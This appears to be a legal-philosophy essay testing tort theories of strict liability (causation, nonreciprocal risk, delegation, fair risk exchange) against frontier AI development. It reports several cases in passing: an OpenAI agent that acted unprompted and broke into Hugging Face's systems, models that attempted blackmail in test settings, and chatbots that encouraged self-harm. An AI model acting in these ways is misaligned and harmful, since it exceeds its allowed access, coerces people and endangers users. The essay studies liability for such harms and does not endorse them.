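A judge deciding today whether frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous would have most of the relevant facts. A few companies train the models, and a great many people use them. The developers have acknowledged serious risks, and the benefits are large and extend well beyond the companies. The judge would still not know whether some of these facts count for or against classifying the activity as abnormally dangerous.

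Whether frontier AI development falls under the exemption for common activities depends on why the exemption exists. If it exists because people who expose one another to similar risks owe each other nothing, the number of developers hardly matters. The judge should ask whether the people a frontier model endangers impose comparable risks on its developer, and most of them do not. If the exemption exists because widespread use is a sign that an activity is valuable, the judge should count the users, which changes the answer. And if strict liability exists to make people do less of whatever stays dangerous despite care, there was never a good reason for the exemption, which is roughly Shavell's complaint.

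The second *Restatement* raises the same difficulty by making strict liability less likely for valuable activities. That makes sense if the rule is meant to discourage activities that do more harm than good, but it is hard to defend if the rule is meant to settle who should pay for the damage from an activity that everyone agrees should continue. Chief Judge Fuld accepted that the blasting in Brooklyn should continue, but still thought it wrong to leave the neighbour to bear the damage.

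For dynamite and tigers these differences rarely matter, because nearly every account of the rule's purpose leads to the same result. The accounts lead to different results for frontier AI, which few developers produce but many people use, and which is dangerous to strangers but also useful to many of them. A judge therefore can't finish applying the test without first deciding why someone who took care should ever be liable.

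## Causing harm as a reason to pay, and harm done through others

The simplest reason to make careful people pay for damage is that they caused it. A dinner guest who trips on a rug and breaks the host's vase has not behaved badly, but most guests would offer to replace it, and few would offer if the cat had broken it. If causing harm is enough to create a duty to pay, a judge only has to decide whether the developer caused the harm, and can ignore how many companies train frontier models and how useful the models are.

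### Epstein's four patterns

The American law professor Richard Epstein defended this view in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973). He wanted strict liability to replace negligence as the rule for accidents between strangers. Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and that test was too loose for his purpose. Annie Harten would have lived but for the blast at Irvington, but she would also have lived if she had stayed at home that day. Epstein therefore described four narrower patterns in which, as people ordinarily speak, one person harms another:

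- Force: A hits B, whether with a fist, a car or a tree stump.
- Fright: A frightens B, who gets hurt while jumping out of the way.
- Compulsion: A compels B to hit C.
- Dangerous conditions: A creates a dangerous condition, and harm to B results. The condition may be a store of energy, such as dynamite in a shed, or a harmless thing that A has left in a dangerous place, such as a roller skate on the stairs.

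A claimant who proves one of these wins unless the defendant has a good defense, for example that the claimant attacked first. It is no defense that the defendant was careful or was forced to act. If A compels B to hit C, B must pay C and can then recover the money from A. Epstein's reason, quoted by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry in *The Impossibility of General Strict Liability* (1988), a leading criticism of the theory, is that B "had the hard choice of harming or being harmed", while C had no choice at all.

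The theory easily covers the classic cases, since the flying stump is an instance of force and the Lancashire reservoir is a dangerous condition. It also has some historical support. According to *Richard Epstein, strict liability, and the history of torts*, later research on the medieval and early modern courts has not overturned Epstein's reading of the older common law. But an old rule can be unjust, so Epstein still needed to explain why causing harm should matter so much. One of his arguments concerned who keeps the benefits of an act, and it does not depend on the four patterns.

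### Honoré on luck

Tony Honoré, an Oxford lawyer and philosopher, gave a deeper explanation in "Responsibility and Luck" (1988). When a risky operation goes well, the patient thanks the surgeon, although the result depended partly on luck. Honoré thought that people could not give up crediting one another with results, because a person credited with none would have no achievements and hardly a history of his own. But he argued that anyone who accepts credit for lucky results has no ground for disowning the harm when luck is bad. He compared acting to placing a bet, and thought the arrangement fair to the losers if the same rules apply to everybody and people of ordinary ability can expect to win more often than they lose. He exempted small children because they can't expect that.

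Honoré called this outcome responsibility, which means being answerable for the results of one's acts, good or bad, without being to blame for them. *Book Review Responsibility and Fault by Tony Honoré* summarises his theory as holding that intervening in the world is enough to make a person responsible. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, addresses the objection that people control only their efforts and should answer only for those, and defends responsibility for bad outcomes even where the person was not at fault. Honoré's own reply to the objection was that negligence law already holds people liable for more than their efforts, since it requires the clumsy and the slow-witted to be as careful as a reasonable person and makes them pay when they can't be.

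Frontier developers take credit for the good outcomes of their models. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On Honoré's reasoning, a company that takes credit for such results must also answer for the harm its model causes, however carefully it tested the model first.

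But answering for something need not mean paying for it. The dinner guest might owe only an apology. Honoré accepted this but said that a legal duty to pay needs a further element, which may be fault or the special risk that a dangerous activity carries. His theory therefore distinguishes the blaster from the ordinary driver, but by the special risk of blasting rather than by the fact of having caused harm. English law seems to fit at least the first part of his theory, that causing harm makes someone a candidate for liability. Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, finds it almost undeniable that defendants may have to compensate without being morally culpable, and says that their liability depends "at most" on responsibility for an outcome.

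### Coase's chimney and Perry's dilemma

The economist Ronald Coase had already attacked the causal idea in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). One of his examples was an English lawsuit of the 1870s. A man had put up a wall beside his neighbour's chimney, and the neighbour's house then filled with smoke whenever the neighbour lit a fire. Removing either the wall or the fires would have kept the smoke out, so Coase concluded that "both parties cause the damage". The same is true of the Brooklyn garage, since its walls would not have cracked without the dynamite, or if the garage had not been there.

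Epstein replied that Coase had ignored grammar, since the subject and object of "A hit B" are not interchangeable. Perry thought this was only a metaphor, which itself needed explaining. The legal economist Guido Calabresi had faced the same problem. In 1961 he argued that each activity should bear the accident costs it causes, but by 1965 he had accepted that no formula could divide the cost of an accident among the activities involved.

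Perry turned this point into a dilemma for the rule that the causer pays. If "cause" has its loose, but-for meaning, the rule applies to both parties and doesn't determine which of them should bear the loss. If it has a narrower meaning, the rule's defenders must justify the narrowing, and Perry argued that Epstein's justification reintroduced fault.

Perry used *Bolton v Stone*, an English case of 1951, to argue that Epstein's theory evaluates the claimant's conduct, and that it would be inconsistent not to evaluate the defendant's in the same way. A batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground, and it struck Miss Stone in the road outside. This looks like a simple case of force, but Epstein allowed defendants to answer that the claimant had created a dangerous condition, and a harmless thing in a dangerous place counts as one. Measuring speeds and distances won't settle whether Miss Stone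 had put herself in a dangerous place by standing within reach of a well-hit ball. Most people would say she hadn't, because a person is entitled to stand in the street, and that is a judgment about how people may behave.

Epstein (2011), in *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, replied to Perry that a rigorous idea of causation under strict liability is both logically possible and workable in practice. *Richard Epstein and the Cold War in Torts* (2011) also defends the four patterns, but as the basis for a theory of wrongs, which concedes part of Perry's point. The patterns do depend on prior views about what people are entitled to, but it doesn't follow that they depend on fault. Ann Spano's right to uncracked walls, if she had one, did not vary with the contractors' skill. Perry's dilemma does seem to establish that someone who relies on causation must also defend a view of rights, and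 explain why Spano's claim to sound walls comes before the contractors' claim to blast. In the mink case, the Washington court in effect put the claim to blast first, because it attributed the loss to the mink's sensitivity.

Perry was more sympathetic to Honoré, though he gave outcome responsibility a smaller role. Miss Stone chose to be in the road and the club chose to play nearby, so both may be outcome-responsible for her injury. Each then has a reason to bear the loss, but neither reason is conclusive. Perry (1992), in *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, surveyed the main arguments for a duty to repair harm, found each of them flawed or incomplete, and proposed a principle in which fault decides who pays. Goldberg and Zipursky (2014), in *Tort Law and Responsibility*, call his attempt to build on Honoré impressive, but they describe tort law as letting victims hold people responsible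 for having *wrongfully* injured them. On that description, showing that a careful blaster is responsible for cracked walls does not establish that he wronged their owner.

### The careful driver

If the causal theory survives these objections, it applies to far more people than the law makes strictly liable. A driver whose tyre bursts without warning and who hits a parked car has used force on it, just as the blaster used force on the garage. Epstein accepted this, writing that someone sitting in a parked car or crossing on a green light has done nothing wrong and deserves the same protection as a landowner. Shavell would also extend strict liability to dangerous common activities, but because of the incentives it creates. According to Finkelstein (1992), in *Tort Law as a Comparative Institution*, Perry raised the problem of scope against another theorist, Jules Coleman, objecting that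 Coleman's reasoning would make people strictly liable for all the reasonably direct results of their voluntary acts.

A defender of the theory can reply that the law on drivers is mistaken, but then the theory no longer explains why dynamite and tigers are special. It would also give a claimant against an AI company the same case as a claimant against a cyclist.

Abbas, in *Corporations Choose Differently*, offers a way to narrow the theory. Critics of strict liability often argue that responsibility requires choice, and that people who take precautions have chosen not to harm anyone. Abbas accepts the first claim but denies that the second is true of businesses with risky new technologies. Before they start, their managers estimate the cost of the accidents that will happen despite every precaution, and go ahead because the expected profit is larger.

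Scale widens the difference between a firm and a private person. Suppose that each careful car journey has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring somebody. A person who makes 25,000 journeys in a lifetime has about a 2.5% chance of ever doing so. The managers of a delivery company that makes ten million journeys a year can expect it to seriously injure about ten people annually, though they don't know who those people will be.

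This is a good reason to treat the company differently from the private driver. But it puts the delivery company in the same class as the blasting company and exempts a private person who keeps one tiger, so it distinguishes actors by size, while the law distinguishes activities by how dangerous they are. A frontier developer with a popular hosted model is in the delivery company's position, because it can predict that some conversations will go badly wrong despite its precautions. Abbas excludes harms that nobody could foresee, so the argument covers only the kinds of failure that the developer knows about.

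### When a stranger opens the cage

Epstein's first pattern involves two people, but many harms from AI involve at least three. De Vynck's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves or gave advice on committing crimes, and in such cases the user acted last.

H. L. A. Hart and Honoré gave the standard account of causing harm through others in *Causation in the Law* (1959). When someone who knows the facts freely and deliberately exploits a situation that another person created, that act normally breaks the causal link between the other person and the harm. For example, a shop that sells a kitchen knife does not cause the stabbing if the buyer deliberately stabs someone with it. Accidents, natural events and the acts of people who are deceived or coerced normally leave the link intact.

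English judges applied a similar idea to escaping water in *Rickards v Lothian* (1913). Somebody had blocked the waste pipe of an upstairs washbasin in a Melbourne building and turned the tap full on, and the flood ruined a tenant's stock below. The jury thought this was malicious. The Privy Council, in London, held that the building's occupier did not have to pay for a stranger's malicious act. It also held that an ordinary water supply was not the kind of special use of land that *Rylands* covered, so the case only weakly supports excusing someone who stores a dangerous thing. Later English judges have nonetheless treated a stranger's act as a general defence to *Rylands* claims.

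The law is harsher on people who keep dangerous animals such as tigers. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes them liable for the damage the animals do, with no exception for cases where a stranger opens the cage. In the United States, § 522 of the second *Restatement* leaves open whether someone carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for harm that a stranger causes deliberately. The Alaska Supreme Court decided such a case in 1978. Thieves had broken into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blown it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable, and did not consider it very extraordinary for thieves to do this.

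If a court applied the Alaska decision's reasoning to stolen model weights, a developer would pay for the harm a thief did with them, even if it had guarded them well. On Hart and Honoré's account, the developer would not pay, because the thief acted freely. The causal ground can support the Alaska result only if theft counts as one of the things that make the stored object dangerous, so that the thief merely sets off an existing danger.

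### A model that acts unprompted

Nobody thinks the chain of causation from the keeper to the injury is broken when a tiger gets out by itself and bites someone. A tiger can't weigh reasons or answer for what it does, so there is no other responsible agent to bear the loss. The keeper also caged it because it might act on its own. The animal's intentions don't matter either. In a 1957 case, the English judge Mr Justice Devlin remarked that a person who had a heart attack on waking to find an escaped tiger on the bed could recover damages even if the tiger's intentions were amiable. He held a circus liable in that case after a frightened elephant chased a dog and knocked down a booth with people inside.

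An AI model that does harm without anyone asking for it, as OpenAI's agent did in July 2026, resembles the tiger in that it can't own property, pay damages or answer to a court, even though it can plan and choose. If its choices broke the chain of causation between developer and harm, a developer could reduce its liability by making its models more independent, which would be absurd. The developer's causal link to the harm is arguably stronger than the tiger keeper's, since keepers don't design tigers. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on examples and written principles, although their control is imperfect.

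The comparison with tigers is weaker on whether models are likely to injure people unless restrained. Ramakrishnan describes experiments in which frontier models attempted blackmail, and even murder, in artificial settings, but adds that researchers dispute what those experiments mean. Very many people use hosted models every day without physical injury. A model may therefore be closer to a dog, and its developer would then be strictly liable only for dangerous tendencies that its own tests had revealed. That would cover much of what worries people about frontier models, but not a tendency that first appeared in the accident.

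Other writers prefer to compare models with employees, because an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Ramakrishnan gives several reasons to doubt the comparison. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy party supplies, and the agent also defrauds somebody in an unrelated deal. An employer would probably not be liable if an employee did the same. Or suppose a model relies on a faulty database that the developer attached to it and tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe. The model may have been as careful as anyone could expect in its position, in which case there is no employee's wrong for the developer to pay for, even though the developer supplied the bad information. The rule on animals has neither gap, because an owner's liability doesn't depend on whether the animal was acting for the owner or behaved reasonably.

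A model that carries out precise instructions is more like a tool than a wild animal, and the person who gives the instructions is the obvious one to hold responsible. The comparison fails when the model does something that no user chose. The model may then have two keepers, the company that runs it and the customer who set it to work, just as one person may own a tiger while another is in charge of it.

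### Three misused models

Ramakrishnan uses three invented cases to show that a general rule of strict liability for misuse would go too far. In the first, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. In the second, a model makes it very easy to send mass e-mails, and a criminal uses it to spread malware to more computers. In the third, a developer shares its model's weights with a university so that the university can retrain the model to specialize in rare diseases. The university retrains it carelessly, and the model misdiagnoses a patient.

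The developer caused all three harms under the but-for test. Ramakrishnan thinks that almost no court would make it pay, and that a rule requiring it to pay would discourage developers from offering useful models. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that the developer could hardly foresee or insure against every misuse.

These cases defeat the loose version of the causal ground, but not Epstein's. The programming tutor did not hit, frighten or compel anybody. If a skilled pupil counted as a dangerous condition, so would every graduate of a computing course. The pupil also chose freely to steal, which breaks the causal chain on Hart and Honoré's account. Honoré's test of credit gives a similar answer, since a driving school may be proud of its pupils in general but doesn't take credit for every journey they make.

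The e-mail case is a little harder if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because those servers then deliver the malicious software. But people don't usually think that a postal service attacked the recipient when it unknowingly delivered a letter bomb, and here too the criminal chose the contents and the targets.

In the hospital case nobody meant any harm, so no deliberate act breaks the chain of causation. The causal ground still doesn't apply to the developer, because the university created the dangerous condition by retraining a model that was sound when the developer handed it over. If the model had contained a hidden flaw that the retraining exposed, the causal ground would apply to the developer too. Courts draw a comparable line for physical goods. In 2012 the California Supreme Court refused to hold the manufacturer of a sound component liable for injuries from a finished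 product that another company had built with it.

The narrow causal ground therefore gives the same results as Ramakrishnan in all three cases, without counting the benefits of the models. It also explains a contrast Ramakrishnan draws between two suicides. In one, a chatbot encourages a user or confirms the delusion that led to the death, and it seems plausible that the family should recover without proving fault. In the other, a lawyer truthfully tells the model that he is researching AI liability, discusses hypothetical cases with it, and later uses something he learned. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable for the lawyer's death, and explains the difference mainly by the effect on developers' incentives. The causal account explains it more directly. The deluded user did not act freely and with knowledge of the facts, but the lawyer did, as far as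 the model could tell.

The narrow ground also covers some misuse. If a customer orders a hosted model to break into a power company, and the model plans and carries out the attack from the developer's servers, the developer has done much more than teach or deliver. The customer's guilt is a reason to make the customer pay first, but it doesn't excuse the developer, just as a client's orders wouldn't excuse a blasting contractor.

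Users who suffer harm themselves are in a different position from strangers, for whom Epstein meant his theory. In his 2011 article he accepts that some form of negligence remains appropriate in medical malpractice, where the patient has agreed to treatment. A person who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis and gets a plausible but wrong one is closer to a patient than to a stranger like Ann Spano. On Epstein's view, the terms between the user and the company would matter much more than the four patterns.

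### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest case for the view that causing harm is a reason to pay for it. It can look like selling a kitchen knife, where any later harm is attributed to the buyer, or like opening a tiger's cage, where the harm is attributed to the person who opened it.

The knife is the better comparison for most uses. Someone who downloads a model, alters it and attacks someone with it acts freely and on his own machine, perhaps years after the model's release. The researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to particular products built for customers' needs, not to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, but agrees that the employee analogy doesn't apply to a model that has left its developer's control. Similarly, a charity that trains a wayward young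 person is not responsible for what he later does in another job.

But the defence in *Rickards* helps defendants who had the thing under control until a stranger interfered, and a developer that publishes a model's weights has deliberately given up control to everyone. Keeping animals offers no close parallel, because someone who sells a tiger stops being its keeper when the buyer takes it home. The developer keeps its own copy of the model and creates an unlimited number of new keepers, most of whom it can't identify.

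Two English criminal cases treat the free act of another person differently. In 1998 the House of Lords held that a company had caused the pollution of a river when an unknown person opened the unlocked tap on its diesel tank. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the company was responsible if the stranger's act was a normal fact of life rather than something extraordinary, and that vandalism was normal. In 2007 the Lords held that a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another had not caused the other's death, because the other had freely injected himself. They said that the reasoning in the diesel case did not apply. When someone removes the safeguards from a published AI model and does harm with it, the first case favours holding that the developer caused the harm, because such removal is now a normal fact of life, while the second favours holding that it did not, because the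 person who removed them is a free and informed adult.

Whether a victim should have a claim against a model's developer depends heavily on whether someone else has altered the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that puts a model online without any attempt to prevent harmful answers. A user downloads it and asks an innocent question, and the model falsely calls somebody an arsonist. No one has altered the model or meant any harm, so the link between the developer and the harm is unbroken. Ramakrishnan finds it much less clear that the victim should have a claim if the developer had installed safeguards and somebody else had removed them and reposted the model.

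A model that gives a malicious user targeted help with a new biological weapon falls between these cases. The user's intention counts against a causal link between the model and the harm. But a working design for a plague is about as close as information can get to Epstein's store of energy, since a small further act releases a very large harm. A defender of the four patterns could reasonably count the design, but not a programming lesson, as a dangerous condition. Perry would answer that the two cases are physically much the same, and that the defender has in fact judged the design to be a risk people should not have to live with.

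Other published models make it even harder to say that any one developer caused the harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has observed that attackers will often get such tools whether or not anyone publishes them openly. If ten developers have published equally capable models, the attacker could have used any of them, so under the but-for test none of the ten caused the attack. To avoid this mistaken result, Richard Wright proposed in 1985 that a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Of the ten models, only the one the attacker used passes this test.

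Under Wright's test, the developer whose model was involved counts as a cause of the harm, but so do the person who removed the safeguards and the person who carried out the attack. Both acted more directly than the developer, and at least one of them meant to do harm. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would still hold the developer liable for five years after publication. One practical reason is that attackers often cannot be found or cannot pay. That may be a good reason, but it would apply equally to a wealthy company that had no part in the harm.

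## Imposing one-sided risks on others

The blasting contractors in Brooklyn put Ann Spano's garage at risk, and nothing she did there put them in comparable danger. The American law professor George Fletcher thought people like her were entitled to payment because of this imbalance. His theory, in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), gives a reason the causal theory lacked for putting the neighbour's claim to undamaged walls before the contractors' claim to blast.

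### The right to equal security

The argument has four steps:

1. Everyone has a right to the same security from risk.
2. Risks that people impose on one another in roughly equal measure cancel out, so nobody owes anything when one of them leads to harm.
3. A person who imposes a nonreciprocal risk, one greater than or different in kind from the risks he receives in return, leaves others less secure than he is.
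4. If that risk leads to harm, he must pay for it, unless he has an excuse.

Fletcher modelled the first step on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of equal liberty. Each person is entitled to "the maximum amount of security compatible with a like security for everyone else".

He had two reasons for the second step. People who take part in a risky activity give up some of their own security to pursue it, so they can't complain when others do the same. Strict liability would also achieve very little between people who impose equal risks on each other. Suppose two neighbours each have a 1% chance every year of doing $10,000 of damage to the other. Each can expect to lose $100 a year whether victims bear their own losses or injurers pay for them, but making injurers pay adds the cost of lawsuits.

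The duty to pay does not depend on whether the activity is worthwhile. A nineteenth-century streetcar company could save its passengers money by accepting occasional derailments, but Fletcher asked why the people hit should bear the loss so that passengers could benefit. In a short retrospective, *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he called his approach Kantian because it protects each person's claims, and its rival utilitarian because it adds up everyone's gains and losses.

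The excuses are compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. One of Fletcher's examples of compulsion was a New York cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman and left it rolling towards a crowd. One of his examples of ignorance was a Utah case in which blasting frightened mother mink into killing 230 of their young. Fletcher thought the blasting company could not have been expected to foresee this. His explanation does not fit the similar case in Washington, where the company doing the blasting won even though the mink ranch had warned it.

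### Aircraft, pets and cars

If an aircraft falls on a house, Fletcher would make the aircraft's owner pay without proof of carelessness, because householders do nothing that endangers planes overhead. If two aircraft collide, each endangered the other, so an owner seeking compensation must prove that the other aircraft was flown or maintained negligently.

Fletcher treated animals the same way. Most people have pets, children or friends who pose some small risk to the neighbours, and these risks offset one another. A tiger poses far more risk than that, as does an unruly horse in a city. In a district full of mills and reservoirs, each owner would threaten the others with flooding, so even the Lancashire reservoir might have been a reciprocal risk there. Fletcher thought *Rylands* would then have been decided the other way.

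The theory also avoids the main problem with the causal ground, which made the careful driver as liable as the careful blaster. Few people blast, but drivers all endanger one another. A driver whose tyre bursts therefore owes nothing to the driver he hits, while one who speeds imposes more risk than the others do and has to pay. Fletcher therefore saw negligence and strict liability as applications of one principle. For negligence, he compared the risk a driver imposes with the risk other drivers impose, and for strict liability, he compared a blaster's risk with that of the community at large.

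Pedestrians are an exception, because a person on foot poses almost no danger to a car. Fletcher accepted that driving imposes a nonreciprocal risk on them. American courts still usually require an injured pedestrian to prove negligence, so on this point his theory is a criticism of the law rather than an explanation of it.

The requirement that an abnormally dangerous activity be uncommon seems to reflect the same idea. If only a few people do something dangerous, most of the people they endanger do not impose the same risk in return. Judges can tell whether an activity is common much more easily than they can measure who endangers whom, so commonness is a convenient proxy for whether the risk is mutual. The proxy fails when an activity is common but its victims take no part in it, as when drivers endanger pedestrians.

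### Counting and comparing risks

Fletcher himself raised some of the hardest questions about his theory, including whether everyone in a community has to take up crop dusting before its risks become mutual, or only half. If a risk were one-sided for anyone who doesn't take part in the activity, a dog owner would owe strict liability to a neighbour who keeps a cat. Avoiding that result requires judging that dogs and cats pose the same kind of risk. Fletcher was less sure whether the same is true of a car and a bicycle, or of one man who plays baseball in the street and another who hunts quail in the woods. He conceded that such judgments depend on metaphors and images.

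Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, argues that this difficulty is fatal to Fletcher's account. She imagines one neighbour who keeps an ocelot, which pounces from high places, and another who hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Their risks match if both are described as "risks from above", but that description also covers the risks created by golfers and people who keep pigeons. Hurd sees no principled way to choose how broadly to describe a risk. A fair comparison would also have to include everything else the neighbours do, since someone whose only pets are goldfish may own a tractor that can roll, a pond that can flood and a store of poison.

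Comparing amounts of expected harm instead of kinds of risk partly solves this problem. Suppose that blasting exposes a house to a 1% chance of $50,000 of damage, an expected loss of $500, while the householder's dog, pond and barbecue together expose the contractors to an expected loss of $5. These risks can be compared without deciding whether they are of the same kind, and the imbalance remains large even if the $5 estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. But this method does not establish how large an imbalance has to be before payment is due, and *Just Strict Liability* criticises Fletcher for leaving that open. The theory therefore gives a clear answer for dynamite but not for closer cases such as pile driving.

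Hurd also doubts that there are objective risks to compare. If physical laws determine events, a safe that doesn't fall was never going to fall, and talk of risk only expresses somebody's ignorance. She asks why a court should judge the parties from a standpoint that belonged to neither of them. One answer is that the court can use the evidence available to a reasonable person at the time, as courts already do in negligence cases. If that standpoint is arbitrary, her objection applies to negligence law as much as to Fletcher's account.

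Another criticism is that one-sided risk can be measured but isn't what matters most. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason behind Fletcher's principle and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Someone who knowingly builds a house beside a working quarry, for example, has a weaker complaint than someone who was there first, although the quarry endangers both equally. This seems right, and it means that one-sidedness can be at most part of the case for payment.

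### Why pay only when harm happens?

Someone who keeps an ocelot makes his neighbours less secure from the day he brings it home. Hurd argues that if he owes them for that loss of security, he should pay from that day, and pay everyone he endangers, whether or not the animal ever bites. On this logic "persons should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms". The law, however, gives nothing to people who were endangered but never hurt.

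Fletcher might say that courts wait for harm because risks are hard to detect before then. Hurd finds this reply weak, because the police don't wait for a reckless driver to hit someone.

A better reply starts from Fletcher's remark that compensation is a surrogate for equal security. The householder near the blasting faces an expected loss of $500. If the contractors are certain to pay for any damage in full, she no longer carries that risk, even if the walls never crack, just as fire insurance protects the owner of a house that never burns. A duty to pay for harm can therefore equalise security in advance, without any tax on risk. But this is true only if the contractors will be able to pay and money can replace what is lost, as it can for a garage but not for Annie Harten, whom the flying stump killed.

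Another approach treats the harm itself, rather than the risk, as the wrong. Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, suggests that common arguments for some strict liability also support, at least at first sight, a general right not to have one's body or property damaged, however careful the injurer was. Under this approach, no one would need to compare the risk from an ocelot with the risk from a safe. But careful drivers who cause damage would also violate this right, and the law would need separate reasons to excuse them, such as the cost of insurance or the danger of deterring useful activities.

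### Leaving care to a machine

*Just Strict Liability*, by the law professor Cristina Tilley, counts Fletcher among the theorists who have never identified what is wrong with creating an extraordinary danger. Tilley argues that the wrong is handing over one's duty of care to something that cannot care. A person who acts directly can notice other people, judge what they are likely to do and change course. Exploding gas can do none of this, so it may hit a passer-by outside the building it was meant to destroy. A blaster who uses explosives saves time and labour by giving up the chance to change course.

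Tilley finds support in early decisions on cars. Georgia judges refused to class cars with dynamite and wild animals because the danger came from "the ferocity of those who drive them". Drivers kept control of their cars, so the judges applied negligence.

The same distinction applies to uses of AI. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Its software could not anticipate people crossing outside a crosswalk, and in the last 5.6 seconds before impact it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Tilley would hold Uber strictly liable because it had left the driving to the car, but would apply negligence to a driver whose car merely warns of obstacles. Strict liability would also apply to a block of flats whose doors open only to faces that a program recognises. Negligence would apply to the Detroit police who arrested the wrong man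 after a program matched his face to a shoplifter's, because officers decided to arrest him.

This is a more definite test than Fletcher's, but it gives some odd results. Tilley treats the driving of Uber's car as fully delegated, although Uber had put a human operator in it to take over in emergencies. The Associated Press once published an automated story that Netflix shares had fallen 71% that year, when they had doubled and then been split seven for one. Tilley calls that use of software extraordinarily dangerous, although it put nobody in physical danger. Tigers also fit the test poorly, because they notice people and adapt to them very well.

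For frontier AI, the test would make liability depend on supervision. A developer whose agent works alone would be strictly liable, but someone who directs a model step by step would be liable only for negligence, even if the task was to design a pathogen. In that case, Fletcher's comparison reflects the danger better. Tilley's argument also relies on the claim, made in 2022, that AI will always struggle to understand social situations as people do. If models come to judge them well, the wrong can only lie in the absence of a human being, and deploying a driverless car that is safer than any human driver would still wrong the people it hits. Tilley accepts that conclusion, but many people would not.

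### A fair exchange of risks

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a more demanding right than Fletcher's. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, unless something overrides it. He must then say what can override it, and he can't require everyone's actual consent, because any resident could then veto all driving in the town, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains.

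Hansson reaches his own rule by correcting simpler ones. A rule that accepts any risk whose total benefits outweigh it would allow one person to be endangered for another's profit. Requiring the benefit to go to the person exposed would rule out traffic, because strangers' journeys don't benefit her. Letting people exchange the same risk would permit traffic, since each person drives and accepts the risk from others' driving. But factories would still be a problem. You may live beside one that makes something you never buy, while people beside a distant factory put up with its fumes so that you can have what it makes. A rule that allows exchanges of different risks and benefits would permit both factories.

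Even that rule would permit a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a fairness requirement, so that people may expose someone to a risk only within a system of shared risks and benefits that leaves her better off and treats her fairly.

Unlike Fletcher's test, this one counts benefits as well as risks, which meets one of Slavny's objections, and it can be used to judge a risk wrong before anyone has been hurt. Hansson also says that when the exchange is fair, the right not to be exposed to risk is overridden but not cancelled. A person hurt under a fair system may therefore still be owed something, and compensation is an obvious candidate.

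The rule's weak point is the word "system", which can be read to cover the whole of modern industry. Nearly everyone is better off with modern industry than without it, so a company could cite vaccines and electric light in defence of almost any new danger. To be useful, the test has to apply to the new risk in particular and depend on whether the people it endangers are still treated fairly once that risk and its benefits are added. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and accepts that it needs to be more specific.

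### Four groups exposed to frontier AI

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends first identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, since one person may fill several of these roles. The heads of a frontier AI developer fill all three, while other people's roles vary.

Rival developers expose each other to similar risks, as two aircraft in the same sky do, because each trains powerful models and could suffer if the other's agent escaped. On Fletcher's theory, neither can claim from the other without showing that the other took more than the usual risks. He also suggested that negligent driving might be a mutual risk among negligent drivers. By that reasoning, if every developer neglected the same precautions, none could claim from the others. Outsiders still could, just as householders can claim for falling wreckage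 after two planes collide. Hugging Face was probably an outsider in this sense when OpenAI's agent broke into its systems in July 2026, because hosting other people's models is a different activity from testing an agent's skill at hacking.

Paying users do not endanger a developer the way it endangers them, so under Fletcher's comparison they have a claim against the developer. That seems too generous, because they chose the product, can stop using it, and get something in return. Both Slavny's considerations and Hansson's test therefore weaken their claim. But these reasons apply only to risks that a customer can escape by leaving. Users who cancel their subscriptions are still exposed to an engineered disease, so paying users are in much the same position as everyone else when it comes to that danger.

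People who never use AI have the clearest claim under Fletcher's theory. They are like people who live under a flight path but never fly. Hansson's test complicates their position, because some of them benefit from AI without knowing it. A patient who has never used a chatbot is safer if a model has helped fix flaws in the hospital's software. A farmer without internet access probably benefits less, but is exposed to the same engineered disease. Whether such people receive a fair share of the benefits is partly a factual question, and the developer has no obvious right to answer it for them.

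People not yet born impose no risk on today's developers, so the risk runs entirely one way. They also have no say in it and no means of avoiding it. They may, however, inherit better medicine than anyone now alive will receive, which Hansson would count as a benefit. If they are harmed, they may be unable to collect compensation. If a released pathogen is still circulating in sixty years, the company responsible may no longer exist when people fall ill, and if a catastrophe prevents future people from being born, there will be nobody to hold a claim.

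### Do a billion users make the risk mutual?

More than a billion people use AI. A developer might argue that the risks of AI have therefore become like those of driving, which people impose on one another and have to put up with.

This argument fails because using a model is different from building one. Drivers endanger one another because they all drive. A person who asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter does not train a model, guard its weights or decide when it is safe to release. Abbas gives the example of a company that knows a new battery chemical can catch fire before anyone fully understands how to prevent it. The company, not its customers, chose to go ahead with that knowledge. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running the agent in a test, so the public was not even using it.

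The argument does work for some harms between users. If two people send agents to buy concert tickets and one agent accidentally spoils the other's order, both people took similar risks, so negligence seems a fair rule between them.

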